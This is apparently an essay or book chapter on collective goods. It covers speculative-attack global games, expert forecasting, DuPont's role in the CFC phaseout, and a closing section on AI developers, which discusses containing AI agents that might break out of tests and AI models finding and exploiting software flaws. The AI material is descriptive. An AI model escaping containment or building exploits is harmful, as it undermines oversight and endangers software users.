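In the model, a central bank keeps its currency at a fixed exchange rate, called a peg, and traders can attack the peg by borrowing the currency and selling it. Attacking costs each trader *t* and pays 1 if the peg falls, so a trader gains 1 − *t* if the attack succeeds and loses *t* if it fails. Traders who stay out get nothing, so nobody can free ride, and the game is a stag hunt.

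The number θ measures the strength of the country's economy. If θ is 0.6, the peg falls when traders with at least 60 percent of total capacity attack. If θ is above 1, the peg survives any attack, and if it is zero or less, the peg falls without one.

If everyone knew that θ was 0.6, there would be two equilibria, one in which all the traders attack and one in which none do. Corsetti and colleagues instead assume that each trader has a slightly different estimate of θ, which leaves only one equilibrium. Traders whose estimates are low enough will attack whatever the others do. Those with slightly higher estimates know that such traders probably exist, so they attack too, and the same reasoning applies to traders with still higher estimates. Similar reasoning starts with traders who think the peg is unbreakable and extends to those with lower estimates. The two lines of reasoning meet at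 a single level of θ. Economists call this type of game a global game.

When all the traders are small and their estimates are precise, the chains meet at 1 − *t*. A trader at the borderline doesn't know how her estimate ranks among the others, so she considers every share of attackers, from none to all, equally likely. The attack succeeds if that share is at least θ, so she gives it a probability of 1 − θ. She breaks even if this probability equals *t*, so the borderline is where θ equals 1 − *t*. If the cost *t* is 0.3, the peg falls when θ is below 0.7.

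A single trader who controlled the whole market would not have to guess what others would do, and with precise information would attack whenever θ was below 1. If θ is between 0.7 and 1, small traders would all profit from attacking together, but they hold back because each doubts that the others will attack.

Corsetti and colleagues then combine one large trader, who controls a share λ of total capacity, with many small ones. The table shows the level of θ below which the peg falls, calculated from their formulas with a cost of 0.3. All traders have precise information, but the large trader's is either much more or much less precise than the small traders'.

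| Large trader's share | Hidden move, worse informed | Hidden move, better informed | Visible first move, worse informed | Visible first move, better informed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.76 if it attacks, 0.56 if not | 1 if it attacks, 0 if not |
| 50% | 0.79 | 0.85 | 0.85 if it attacks, 0.35 if not | 1 if it attacks, 0 if not |
| 80% | 0.91 | 0.94 | 0.94 if it attacks, 0.14 if not | 1 if it attacks, 0 if not |

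When the small traders can't see what a better-informed large trader does, the borderline is λ + (1 − λ)(1 − *t*), an average of the two benchmarks weighted by capacity. If the large trader has half the capacity, the borderline is halfway between 0.7 and 1. A worse-informed large trader has less effect because its choice is harder to predict, and it has no effect if its share is no greater than *t*. The peg always becomes more vulnerable when the large trader is better informed, but not always when it is larger. Over some ranges, greater size can make the peg slightly safer, though never safer than with no large trader.

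The large trader has the largest effect when it moves first in public. If it is much better informed, the small traders ignore their own estimates and copy it. The peg then falls whenever the large trader attacks and θ is below 1, and survives whenever the large trader holds back and θ is above 0. The large trader's size no longer matters, because the small traders are responding to its information.

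If the large trader is worse informed, its move reveals little about the economy but still shows the other traders how its share of the capacity will be used. If a trader with half the capacity holds back, the borderline falls to 0.35, half of what it would be if all the traders were small. Seeing the large trader refuse to attack can therefore discourage the others as effectively as seeing it attack can encourage them.

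These results assume that the large trader profits from a devaluation. Corsetti and colleagues note that a pension fund with large investments in the country might prefer the peg to survive, and its presence would then make an attack less likely. *Defense Feedback and Global-Game Selection* (Lukyanov and Yosifov, 2026) models a large investor who can secretly pay to defend the peg. The investor does so only when the economy seems weak enough to need help but strong enough to save. In one numerical example, this brings back three equilibria, two in which the investor sometimes defends the peg and one in which it never does. Even someone who knew all the payoffs could not tell which of the three the traders expected.

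### Large traders in the laboratory and the market

Laboratory experiments support the claim that a large trader emboldens small ones. In *Experimental Analysis on the Role of A Large Speculator in Currency Crises*, Arikawa, Suzuki-Löffelholz and Taketa (2005) tested the model and found that the results agreed with its predictions. They also found signs that limiting a large speculator's size and removing the limit do not have equal and opposite effects.

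In *Speculative Attacks*, Cheung and Friedman (2008) let players join or leave an attack at any moment. Attacks succeeded in 233 of the 344 cases where they could have, and more often when one player was larger than the rest. But making that player even larger or better informed did not significantly increase its impact. This is evidence that information matters less than the model implies, although Cheung and Friedman did not build their game to match any one theory.

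The game also gave players a reason to wait. Attacking early meant giving up income until the peg fell, so players did better to let others start. Once one more attacker would be enough to break the peg, they did better to attack, because only those already attacking when it fell shared in the gain.

Real traders face a similar choice. Bjønnes, Holden and colleagues (2014), in *'Large' versus 'small' players*, examined weekly trading during three attacks on the Norwegian krone, in 1992, 1997 and 1998, and one on the Swedish krona in 1998. They treated foreign traders as the large players because foreigners generally traded larger amounts than locals. The foreigners moved last in all three Norwegian attacks and early in the Swedish one. Bjønnes and colleagues attribute this difference to the interest a trader gives up by selling a currency early. Swedish interest rates did not rise during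 the attack, so waiting would have saved little.

A large actor that has done nothing may therefore be waiting until acting costs less, so its inaction is weaker evidence of its intentions than the model with a visible first move implies. Rumours are also unreliable. Bjønnes and colleagues point out that a large trader may want others to believe it is already selling, because that encourages them to sell too.

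### Several followers

With more than one follower, a visible first move may not determine what the followers do. *The Signaling Role of Leaders in Global Games* (Kyriazis and Lou, 2022) analyzes a model in which a leader decides whether to invest in a new technology, and the followers decide after seeing the leader's choice. Investing is worth more to each player when more of the others invest.

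Suppose there are one leader and two followers. Each actor gains 0.3 if all three invest, loses 0.2 if it invests with only one other, and loses 0.7 if it invests alone. Once the leader has invested, a follower that invests still loses 0.2 unless the other follower does too, so the followers are in a stag hunt with each other.

The leader's move can also help followers who are unsure what the technology is worth. A leader who knows its value and shares their interests would invest only if it expected to gain, and followers can infer this from its investment. Kyriazis and Lou prove that this inference leads everyone to invest whenever joint investment is worthwhile, provided the followers' own information is imprecise enough. If that information is more precise, each follower may rely on its own estimate and worry about the other's. One of the paper's examples is a country that adopts an environmental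 policy in the hope that others will follow.

### Why the expected number of participants misleads

Suppose each of three actors, A, B and C, has a 50 percent chance of joining an agreement. The expected number of participants is 1.5, even if their decisions depend on one another. The table compares the case where all three decide independently with the case where B and C always do what A does.

| Number who join | Independent decisions | B and C follow A |
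|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.5% | 50% |
| 1 | 37.5% | 0% |
| 2 | 37.5% | 0% |
| 3 | 12.5% | 50% |

If the agreement needs all three actors, its chance of success is 12.5 percent when they decide independently and 50 percent when B and C follow A. If it needs any two, the chance is 50 percent either way. If one actor is enough, as with a best-shot good, following A lowers the chance from 87.5 to 50 percent. If B always does the opposite of A, the three can never all join, even if each has a 50 percent chance of joining.

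The links between actors' decisions matter less when each actor is very likely to join. With three actors at 90 percent, the chance that all of them join must be between 70 and 90 percent. Learning about the links therefore helps forecasters of unanimous participation most when the individual decisions are in doubt.

A forecast can start with the actor the others watch. Suppose A has a 50 percent chance of joining, and B and C each have a 90 percent chance if A joins and a 10 percent chance if it doesn't. B and C each have a 50 percent chance overall. The chance that all three join is 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 40.5 percent. If A joins publicly, that chance rises to 81 percent.

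If A's decision is still secret and B joins because of what it has learned about A, the chance that all three join also rises to 81 percent, since B's decision is good evidence of A's. But if someone pays B to join regardless of A, the chance rises only to 45 percent, because the payment has no effect on A or C. A forecaster can therefore learn a lot from B's joining even when paying B to join is a poor way to bring about the agreement.

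### How well experts predict single actors

This method's accuracy depends on the estimates that go into it, particularly the estimate for the actor who matters most. The United States Supreme Court, where nine named judges vote, is a useful test. For the term that began in October 2002, *Competing Approaches to Predicting Supreme Court Decision Making* (Martin, Quinn and colleagues, 2004) compared case forecasts by 83 legal experts with those of a statistical model that used six simple facts about each case.

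The experts predicted 67.9 percent of the individual votes correctly and the model 66.7 percent. But the experts were right about only 59.1 percent of the outcomes, compared with 75 percent for the model. Martin and colleagues attribute much of this gap to Justice Sandra Day O'Connor, who often cast the deciding vote and whose votes the experts predicted less accurately than any other judge's. However, the model had 628 earlier decisions by the same nine judges, and forecasters rarely have that many comparable decisions by the same firms or governments.

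Experts do worse when the parties respond to each other. Green and Armstrong (2004), in *Value of expertise for forecasting decisions in conflicts*, gave people written descriptions of eight real conflicts, including a hostile takeover bid, a pay dispute and two countries preparing for war over water, and asked them to predict the decisions from a short list. Experts were right 32 percent of the time and students 29 percent, compared with 28 percent for guessing. None of the eight expert forecasts for the takeover was correct. Experts with at least five years' experience did no better than those with less.

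Green and Armstrong had disguised the conflicts or chosen obscure ones, so the experts could not use what they knew about the people involved. But experts can misjudge even an actor they know well. Good Authority's *Who predicted Russia's military intervention?* reports a poll of 905 international relations scholars in the last days of February 2014. Only 14 percent expected Russia to intervene militarily in Ukraine, and Russian forces controlled the airport at Sevastopol by 28 February. Scholars who specialized in Russia or international security did somewhat better than the rest.

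Scholars did better in the next such poll on Ukraine. According to Marginal Revolution's *Data on IR scholars and their views on Russia/Ukraine*, 56 percent of the scholars who answered a survey that opened in December 2021 expected Russia to use force against Ukrainian troops or in new parts of the country within a year. Another 20 percent did not, and 24 percent said they didn't know. The question would have covered a small incursion as well as the full-scale invasion that followed, so the results don't show how many scholars foresaw the invasion.

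Some forecasting methods appear to be more accurate than unaided judgement. Green (2021) tested several on the same kind of conflict in *Forecasting Decisions in Conflicts*. Twenty-one game theorists forecast no better than chance. Experts who systematically compared each conflict with similar past cases did better than chance, and the most accurate forecasts came from students who acted out the parties' roles and negotiated with one another.

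Wharton Magazine's *How to Decide U.S. Policy in Iran, North Korea, Egypt, Libya* describes a study in which people thought through each party's role on their own instead of acting it out. Naval postgraduate students were right 31 percent of the time and business students 33 percent, again close to chance. The role players may have done better because they had to respond to what the other side actually did, while someone working alone has to guess.

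## DuPont's 1986 reversal and the phaseout of CFCs

In September 1986, the American chemical company DuPont, the world's largest producer of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), announced that it supported an international limit on CFC emissions. CFCs cooled refrigerators, propelled sprays, filled insulating foam and cleaned electronic parts. A year later, governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol, a treaty that required them to halve CFC production. DuPont appears to have brought the others along, but whether it did depends on what it supported, what it stood to gain and who acted next.

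### From the first warning to the ozone hole

In 1974, the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that CFCs drift up to the stratosphere, break down and release chlorine, which destroys ozone. A single chlorine atom can destroy many ozone molecules. The ozone layer absorbs ultraviolet radiation that causes skin cancer and damages crops, and CFCs thin it wherever they are released. Protecting it is therefore a collective good that producers provide by limiting their output of CFCs.

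In the mid-1970s, DuPont had more than half of the US capacity to produce CFCs and nearly a quarter of the world's, according to *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997). It promised in 1974 to stop making CFCs if scientists proved them harmful, according to *DuPont and the Limits of Corporate Environmentalism* (Rome, 2019). It also urged Congress to wait two or three years for more research. A company spokesman estimated that industries relying on CFCs contributed $8 billion a year to the US economy and employed 200,000 people.

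In 1975, Johnson Wax announced that it would stop using CFCs in its spray cans. Other makers of household products did the same, which put as much as a quarter of DuPont's CFC business at risk. The US government banned nonessential CFC sprays in 1978. Canada, Norway and Sweden adopted similar bans, but most European producers went on selling CFCs for sprays. Maxwell and Briscoe report an estimate that American producers lost 20 percent of the global market because of the ban. The ban also left them with more factories than they needed, and the price of CFCs, adjusted for inflation, stayed flat for more than a decade.

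According to *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection* (Falkner 2005), DuPont spent some $70 million on substitutes in the late 1970s. It found several candidates, but they were too toxic or too expensive to compete with CFCs, and it stopped funding the research at the start of the 1980s. The pressure to regulate eased around the same time. In 1980, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had proposed extending controls beyond sprays, and DuPont had helped organize a trade association of producers and users, the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy, to oppose them. But the new Reagan administration had little interest in further controls, and the National Academy of Sciences cut its estimate of eventual ozone loss to between 2 and 4 percent.

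In 1985, British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. Nobody had predicted such a large or rapid loss of ozone, and scientists disagreed about whether CFCs or natural processes had caused it. The same year, 43 countries met in Vienna and completed a convention that committed them to "appropriate measures" to protect the ozone layer. The convention set no limits on CFCs, but the countries agreed to negotiate a binding agreement in 1987.

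### What DuPont supported in 1986

In June 1986, with world production of CFCs growing again, two DuPont scientists began to assess what this growth would do to the ozone layer. They found that it would cause significant ozone losses in almost every scenario they tested. They concluded that the world should hold production at its existing level, and senior management agreed.

In its public statement that September, DuPont was less specific. It supported a protocol under the Vienna Convention "to limit world-wide CFC emissions". It reasoned that scientists could not yet specify a safe rate of growth and might need decades to do so. It still saw no immediate danger from current emissions, but accepted that significant ozone loss would follow if they rose to three to five times that level.

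DuPont argued that "only cooperative action among countries will be effective" and asked that any further US regulation be consistent with international agreements. It did not call for a phaseout or any reduction, and it did not say at what level governments should set the limit. It also did not offer to cut its own output if its competitors did not cut theirs.

DuPont also said that, with the right incentives, companies could bring CFC substitutes to market in volume in "roughly five years", the time needed for safety tests, new factories and changes to equipment. Neither the market nor regulation had yet provided those incentives. Maxwell and Briscoe report that the substitutes were expected to sell for 5 to 10 times as much as the two most common CFCs. Refrigerator makers could afford this because the coolant was a small part of their costs, but they had no reason to pay more while CFCs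 were available.

Even among American companies, DuPont was not the first to go public. It worked behind the scenes to persuade members of the Alliance, a coalition of about 500 American companies, then waited for the Alliance to announce its new position before revealing its own. Falkner's claim that DuPont "single-handedly" destroyed the industry's united front against international controls may be a fair description of its influence, but not of the order in which the companies went public.

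### From a 50 percent cut to a phaseout

DuPont and the EPA still disagreed about how fast to phase out CFCs. The EPA and environmental groups wanted to do it within ten years, while DuPont preferred 20 to 30. The treaty governments signed in Montreal in September 1987 froze production and consumption at 1986 levels, then required cuts reaching 50 percent before the end of the century. DuPont supported the treaty, although it continued to argue publicly that the science justified a limit but not an immediate reduction.

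Aircraft measurements over Antarctica soon linked chlorine to the ozone hole, and in March 1988 a panel of scientists reported that ozone had already fallen by 1.7 to 3 percent in the northern hemisphere, and by up to 6 percent in winter. A DuPont scientist was the panel's only member from industry. In less than a week, DuPont's senior management accepted a recommendation to stop making CFCs altogether, and the company announced its support for a total phaseout.

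This time, DuPont moved before the other large producers and without its trade association. Its vice president for external affairs had warned that another company might go first and take the credit. Some of DuPont's customers, who owned billions of dollars' worth of equipment that ran on CFCs, worried about where they would get supplies.

In London in June 1990, governments agreed to end CFC production by 2000 and created a fund to help developing countries pay for the change. The United States later moved its own deadline up to the end of 1995, after DuPont encouraged the EPA to speed up. *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (Sunstein, 2007) reports that global emissions of ozone-depleting chemicals had fallen by more than 95 percent by the mid-2000s.

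### Why DuPont changed its position

DuPont said that it had followed the science. Its chairman, Richard Heckert, said that the company had not hesitated once it had hard evidence, and another official told Congress that nobody had discussed the financial effects in the week of the 1988 decision. In *Banning chlorofluorocarbons*, Haas (1992) also gives scientists a central role. He argues that a network of atmospheric scientists and policymakers influenced both DuPont and the US government, which changed the circumstances in which other firms and governments had to decide.

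This explanation fits the speed of the 1988 decision well. It fits the 1986 decision less well, because DuPont then described the uncertainties as large and scientists had not yet established what caused the ozone hole. European producers had access to the same published research but still opposed strict limits. Falkner similarly points out that the panel's report didn't dictate any policy in 1988, and that most industries that used CFCs continued to defend the terms agreed in Montreal.

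Maxwell and Briscoe put more weight on profit. CFCs had become a cheap bulk product that earned little, and DuPont had to offer its largest customers substantial discounts. Substitutes would be specialized products with fewer competitors and higher margins, and DuPont had the research skills and a head start. Some observers also suspected that expiring patents had influenced the company, but its officials denied this.

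But profit alone doesn't explain the timing. Around 1980, prices were already flat and DuPont knew of possible substitutes, but it responded by ending its research rather than asking for a treaty. By 1986, CFC use was growing again, the ozone hole had alarmed the public, and governments were preparing to negotiate.

The threat of American regulation had also returned. EPA officials said publicly that only an immediate cut of 85 percent would stop chlorine from accumulating in the atmosphere. According to Maxwell and Briscoe, DuPont's environmental manager for CFCs and the director of the Alliance both believed that strict domestic rules were inevitable unless industry acted. An international treaty would be weaker and would also bind foreign competitors. American producers had good reason to want that, since they had lost much of the market for sprays to a law that applied only at home.

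Public pressure probably influenced DuPont mainly through the threat of regulation. In the 1970s, it had reduced sales directly, as spray makers stopped using CFCs before the government required them to. In 1986, the image of a hole in the sky attracted far more attention than a gradual decline in ozone had, and gave regulators and environmental groups a stronger case. Because the scientific news, the public alarm and the prospect of regulation arrived together, no one can tell from the timing how much each of them mattered.

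The decision is also weak evidence that DuPont had a general commitment to the environment. The company used its CFC phaseout as a leading example of the "corporate environmentalism" that its new chief executive, Edgar Woolard, called for in 1989. Rome finds that DuPont changed dramatically in the following decades but still had a poor record in some areas. It also belonged briefly to the Global Climate Coalition, which opposed climate legislation.

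### A treaty that binds the competition

Profit and fear of regulation can lead to the same decision, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a large producer sells 100 units of CFCs at a profit of 1 each, and would have to spend 50 to develop substitutes. Under a worldwide treaty, it would sell 40 units of substitutes. Under a law that applied only in the United States, it would sell 20, because foreign customers would buy CFCs from its competitors. If it switched voluntarily, it would sell none. The table shows the producer's total profit for two possible margins on substitutes.

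| | Substitutes earn 5 per unit | Substitutes earn 3 per unit |
|---|---|---|
| No new rules | 100 | 100 |
| Worldwide treaty | 150 | 70 |
| US law only | 50 | 10 |
| Producer switches alone | −50 | −50 |

If substitutes earn 5 per unit, the producer wants a treaty even if it faces no threat of US regulation. If they earn 3, it would rather have no rules, but it will still support a treaty if it thinks the chance of a US law without a treaty is more than one in three, because it then expects to earn less than 70 by holding out. In both cases, it would lose heavily by switching alone.

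DuPont's behaviour before 1986 is closer to the lower-margin case, because the company knew of substitutes when regulation seemed unlikely and did not seek a treaty. But its expectations about prices may also have changed, so the history does not rule out the higher-margin case.

The treaty could also hurt some of DuPont's competitors more than it hurt DuPont. In the example, a small firm that sells 10 units of CFCs makes a profit of 10. If it could sell 4 units of substitutes at a profit of 5 each, it would earn 20, less than the 50 it would have to spend to develop them. Economists call this raising rivals' costs. A firm may welcome a rule that is expensive for everyone if its competitors are less able to afford it.

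*A critical review of the successful CFC phase-out* (Gareau, 2010) argues that, for this reason, the treaty was the best available outcome for the large producers. The owners of the three smallest American producers had all sold them by 1989. In the London negotiations, governments also rejected a requirement that companies license their technology, which would have helped producers in developing countries compete.

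A limit on output could also raise prices, which DuPont could not do alone even with over half of American capacity. Under dominant-firm leadership, the largest firm in a market sets a price and the smaller ones follow. But if DuPont had cut its output to raise the price, its competitors could have used their idle factories to make up the difference. A treaty that froze everyone's output while demand grew would have prevented this, much as an enforceable cartel would. Maxwell and Briscoe acknowledge that outsiders might have seen DuPont's proposal as a way to prop up prices. Congress evidently expected producers to gain in this way, because in 1990 it imposed a tax on windfall profits from the restricted supply of CFCs.

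DuPont could not be sure of these profits. Edward Parson, a historian of the ozone negotiations whom Gareau cites, doubted that DuPont accepted the treaty because it expected to earn more, and stressed that the market for substitutes was risky. Later events support him on the risks. Electronics firms switched to water-based cleaning or redesigned their products to need no cleaning, instead of waiting for DuPont's substitute. Falkner reports that world consumption of the CFC they had used fell from 276,700 tonnes in 1988 to 126,500 in 1992. Congress also restricted some of the substitutes DuPont was counting on, because they too damaged the ozone layer, though less than CFCs did.

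### Did DuPont tip the others?

DuPont alone was not a tipping set in 1986, because its change of position did not lead all the other producers to change theirs. European producers suspected that DuPont had made a breakthrough in CFC substitutes and wanted to exploit it. They reluctantly accepted the idea of a limit, but only one that allowed some growth, and the French producer Atochem opposed the treaty until the end of the negotiations.

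The European producers' suspicion was reasonable, because when a firm supports a rule that may hurt its competitors more than itself, the competitors may conclude that the rule is bad for them. DuPont had the same worry about the Europeans, and its support for the treaty depended on assurances from American officials that the terms would not favor European producers.

DuPont had more influence on its own government. Mostafa Tolba, who led the UN Environment Programme, believed that the American companies' new position led the United States to support a freeze followed by cuts and an eventual ban (cited in Auffhammer, Morzuch and Stranlund, 2003, *Production of Chlorofluorocarbons in Anticipation of the Montreal Protocol*). But the EPA already wanted strict controls, so DuPont may have removed an obstacle more than it changed the government's position.

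The case for tipping is stronger in 1988. That December, nine months after DuPont's announcement, the German producer Hoechst also backed an eventual phaseout. In April 1989 it set a 1995 target, which Solvay, the only other German producer, also adopted. Germany then pressed the rest of the European Community to move faster. Falkner sees Hoechst as following DuPont's lead, but Hoechst had other reasons to act. A German parliamentary commission had just called for a 95 percent cut, environmental groups were campaigning against the company, and CFCs brought in only 0.5 percent of its revenue. An executive at ICI, the main British producer, said of DuPont's announcement that it had been clear for some time that CFCs would eventually disappear.

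At first, the prospect of an international agreement made DuPont's CFC substitutes profitable at least as much as the substitutes made the agreement possible. Heal and Kunreuther, who treat the case as an example of tipping, argue that a new technology from DuPont made the agreement profitable, but no such technology was ready for sale in 1986. DuPont had known of the leading candidates since the 1970s, yet it still needed about five years to bring them to market and a rule that would make customers pay for them. It revived its research in 1986 and spent over $30 million on it in 1988 and over $45 million in 1989, once the treaty had made a market likely.

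Heal and Kunreuther's account fits the later negotiations better. As companies replaced CFCs in sprays and electronics, and DuPont and ICI raced to produce a new coolant, governments could agree to a total phaseout, which the industry had called impractical in 1987. Falkner emphasizes that governments depended on the companies because they never seriously considered developing substitutes themselves. But the companies that used CFCs made some of the most important changes, often with technology that DuPont did not sell.

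The treaty also gave governments reasons to join that DuPont's decision alone could not have given them. It took effect once 11 countries that together accounted for two thirds of the world's CFCs had ratified it. Members had to stop importing CFCs from nonmembers one year after it took effect, and products containing CFCs about four years after. Each new member shrank the market open to nonmembers, as with the tariff in the earlier example of a climate treaty. Developing countries had ten extra years to comply as long as they used few CFCs, and the London fund later covered some of their costs.

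### The United States as the privileged actor

DuPont stood to lose by giving up CFCs alone, so it was not a privileged actor in Olson's sense. Its competitors would have taken its customers, and the benefits of a thicker ozone layer would have gone mainly to the public. But Sunstein, drawing on Barrett's book *Environment and Statecraft*, concludes that the United States as a whole had so much to lose from ozone depletion that it would have gained by making the cuts in the Montreal Protocol even if no other country had.

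Most of that gain came from protecting the health of Americans. The estimate also depended on a fairly low discount rate, the rate at which economists reduce the value of future benefits to compare them with present costs. A higher rate would have reduced the gain, because much of the harm would have fallen on later generations. But the benefits exceeded the costs by so much that Sunstein does not consider the negotiations a prisoner's dilemma for the United States. Several other countries also made cuts that the treaty did not require of them.

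If this is right, k was 1 for the countries that negotiated the treaty, though not for the companies that made CFCs. The United States had reason to act alone, but it still worked hard for an agreement. A privileged actor usually provides less of a good than the group would like, and the United States had already seen the limits of acting alone. After scientists first raised the alarm, world production of CFCs fell by an average of 3.5 percent a year until 1982, helped by the American ban on sprays. From 1983 to 1987 it rose by about 6 percent a year, as other uses grew and European companies kept selling CFCs for sprays. An American phaseout would have given the ozone layer some protection, but a worldwide one would protect it far more, which would benefit Americans too.

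The United States' willingness to act alone may also have helped it negotiate. Gareau points out that foreign producers preferred a treaty to the risk that the United States would pass its own law and block imports of CFC products. Unlike a threat by DuPont to leave the market, this threat was credible, because the United States would have gained by carrying it out.

### Did producers expand before the treaty?

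A treaty that sets cuts as a percentage of past output gives producers a reason to raise their output before it takes effect. Under a 50 percent cut, a country that raises its baseline output from 100 units to 120 raises its later limit from 50 to 60. Auffhammer and colleagues looked for this behaviour in the production of the two main CFCs from 1958 to 1987. They treated the United States and the rest of the world, mostly Europe and Japan, as two players who each chose their output in response to the other's. The table shows their estimates of how many extra tonnes each side produced for every extra tonne from the other.

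| | 1958–1974 | 1975–1982 | 1983–1987 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 0.84 | 0.61 | 0.58 |
| Rest of the world | 1.06 | 1.69 | 1.78 |

Over time, American producers responded less strongly and producers elsewhere responded more strongly. Auffhammer and colleagues estimate that these changes added about 200,000 tonnes to world production in the years before the treaty, roughly 1 percent of all the CFCs ever made. They interpret this as strong evidence that producers outside the United States were preparing for the negotiations.

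However, almost nine tenths of the change on each side had already occurred by the 1975–1982 period, when Auffhammer and colleagues say no treaty was planned. The American ban on sprays is a more likely cause of that earlier change, since it restrained American companies and let others take their markets. Auffhammer and colleagues also had only 30 years of data and no separate figures for European countries, so they could not check whether the countries that most opposed the treaty had expanded the most. Producers had an incentive to expand, but these results are weak evidence that many acted on it.

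### Methyl bromide

The same treaty has worked less smoothly for methyl bromide, a pesticide that American farmers used mainly to sterilize the soil for strawberries and tomatoes. Methyl bromide also destroys ozone, and in the mid-1990s the treaty's experts calculated that eliminating it would reduce chlorine and bromine in the stratosphere more than any other step still available. In 1991, the United States used about 25,000 tonnes, almost 40 percent of the world total.

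The companies that made methyl bromide had no substitutes to sell. Gareau describes how they joined the treaty's technical committee on the chemical and fought for it to conclude that no alternatives existed. Parson found that the committee's leaders met the kind of obstruction they had expected from CFC producers but had not encountered. American growers also feared losing sales to competitors abroad, especially in China, which grew strawberries with very little methyl bromide.

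In 1997, governments agreed that industrialized countries would stop using methyl bromide by 2005, with some exemptions. The rules for these exemptions were much looser than those for CFCs. To keep using a CFC, a country had to show that the use was critical for health, safety or the functioning of society. For methyl bromide, a government only had to find that going without it would cause "a significant market disruption".

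The United States asked for large exemptions. When other countries resisted in 2003, its delegate warned that a refusal could "shatter the fragile coalition" that supported the treaty at home. Gareau interprets this as a threat to withdraw, although the delegate made no such threat in the words Gareau quotes. Governments reluctantly allowed American strawberry and tomato growers almost 10,000 tonnes for 2005. By 2009, the United States had over 90 percent of the world's exemptions.

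The comparison supports the view that profitable substitutes made the CFC phaseout easier, because the treaty and the most important country were the same in both cases. But users' interests differed as well as producers'. The costs of giving up CFCs were spread across many industries and were minor for most of them, while methyl bromide mattered a great deal to a small number of growers in California and Florida. Those growers had as much reason to organize against a ban as Olson's farmers had to lobby for a tariff.

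A phaseout also does not always need a profitable substitute. Halons are firefighting chemicals that destroy ozone. Companies stopped making them by 1993, well before chemical alternatives were fully on the market. Users could manage with the large stocks they already had by reducing releases from tests and leaks, which had accounted for much of the halon they bought.

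## Which collective goods a few AI developers and states can carry or block

AI safety consists of several collective goods, whereas the companies that made CFCs all affected a single one, the ozone layer, in the same way. A developer can make AI safer by finding flaws in widely used software, keeping its models from breaking out of their tests, or delaying a more powerful model. One company's discovery of a flaw can protect everyone, but its delay may achieve little if competitors carry on.

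### How few the actors are

A few American companies train the strongest models. In September 2026, the independent evaluator Artificial Analysis gave its top score of 53 to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 scored 48, and Google's Gemini 4 Neon joined the leaders in November. The best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are mostly Chinese. GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 led that group in September, while Qwen3.8 scored 40 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 36.

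Estimates of how far open models lag behind closed ones depend on what they measure. The research organization Epoch AI found in May 2026 that the best open models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the lag in hacking and other cyber skills at six to seven months. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had earlier measured a lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten. *How far behind are open models?* found a gap of four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten on tests with private ones. All these estimates compare only models that outsiders can test. Companies keep some of their strongest models to themselves, so the real gap may be larger.

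Computing power is concentrated too, though its owners are not always the developers. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. OpenAI used about 10 to 15 percent of the world's supply at the end of 2025. Together, OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI labs inside Google and Meta probably used less than half. The chipmaker Nvidia gets about half of its data-centre revenue from four or five customers. Google, AMD, Amazon and China's Huawei also supply AI chips.

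The United States can compel more of these actors than any other state, because the leading closed developers, the five largest owners of computing power and Nvidia are all American. China has similar power over the developers of the best open models. Neither government can recall a model that people have already downloaded. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield warned in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) that AI companies can generally relocate to escape national rules. This would now be harder for a company that needs enormous data centres.

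The lags and shares above are estimates from data. The classification in the next table is a judgment about how each good works.

| Collective good | What mainly determines it | Who could carry it | Who could block it | Minimal coalition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding software flaws | The best search | One developer with a leading model | Nobody | One developer, if it gains enough |
| Fixing software flaws | The people who maintain and use each program | Nobody for all software | Each program's maintainers, for that program | One developer and one maintainer, program by program |
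| Containing AI agents | The least careful developer | Nobody | Any developer with capable enough agents | Nearly all such developers, or the states that can bind them |
| A slower pace | How many capable developers stay outside | Probably no single developer | Any outsider able to reach the frontier | Possibly the United States and China |
| Shared standards | Who adopts them and who checks | Perhaps a few large developers or their suppliers | Competitors that gain by refusing | Not yet clear |

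### Finding software flaws and fixing them

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic launched Project Glasswing with Apple, Google, Microsoft, the Linux Foundation and other organizations. They used Claude Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic had not released, to look for flaws in important software before attackers could exploit them. By 22 May, Anthropic and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Mozilla fixed 271 in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with an older model.

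Finding a flaw is a best-shot good, because one discovery is enough for everyone. Anthropic also had private reasons to pay for the search. Its own systems run on much of the open-source software it scanned, and the security expert Bruce Schneier, in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, called the project "a fantastic PR move". Anthropic's decision to go ahead suggests it expected to gain, but nobody outside the company can compare its gain with its costs, so calling it a privileged actor in Olson's sense is a judgment.

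Anthropic could not fix other people's software alone. Its scan of more than 1,000 open-source projects found 23,019 possible flaws. Reviewers, mostly from independent security firms, checked 1,752 that its model had rated as serious and confirmed that 1,587 were real. By late May, Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to the projects' maintainers, who had fixed 75 of them. Some maintainers, often volunteers, asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly.

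A little over three months later, the backlog was still large. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, counted 26,153 findings, of which Anthropic's public ledger listed only 202 as fixed. Anthropic's dashboard listed 421, still under 2 percent. These figures exaggerate the failure somewhat, since many findings are minor or unverified. Among flaws rated by both Anthropic's model and the maintainers, the model rated 91.5 percent as serious and the maintainers 51.3 percent.

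The coalition needed to fix a single program can be as small as Anthropic and Mozilla. A maintainer who ignores a report leaves that program's users exposed but doesn't stop other maintainers from fixing their own programs. Users also have to install the fix, and until they do, publishing it can help attackers. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that the open model GLM-5.3 had used public Firefox fixes that had not yet reached users to build working attacks on six releases, for about $1,000 each. Anthropic's lead gives maintainers some time, but the measured lag in cyber skills suggests only months.

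### Containing AI agents

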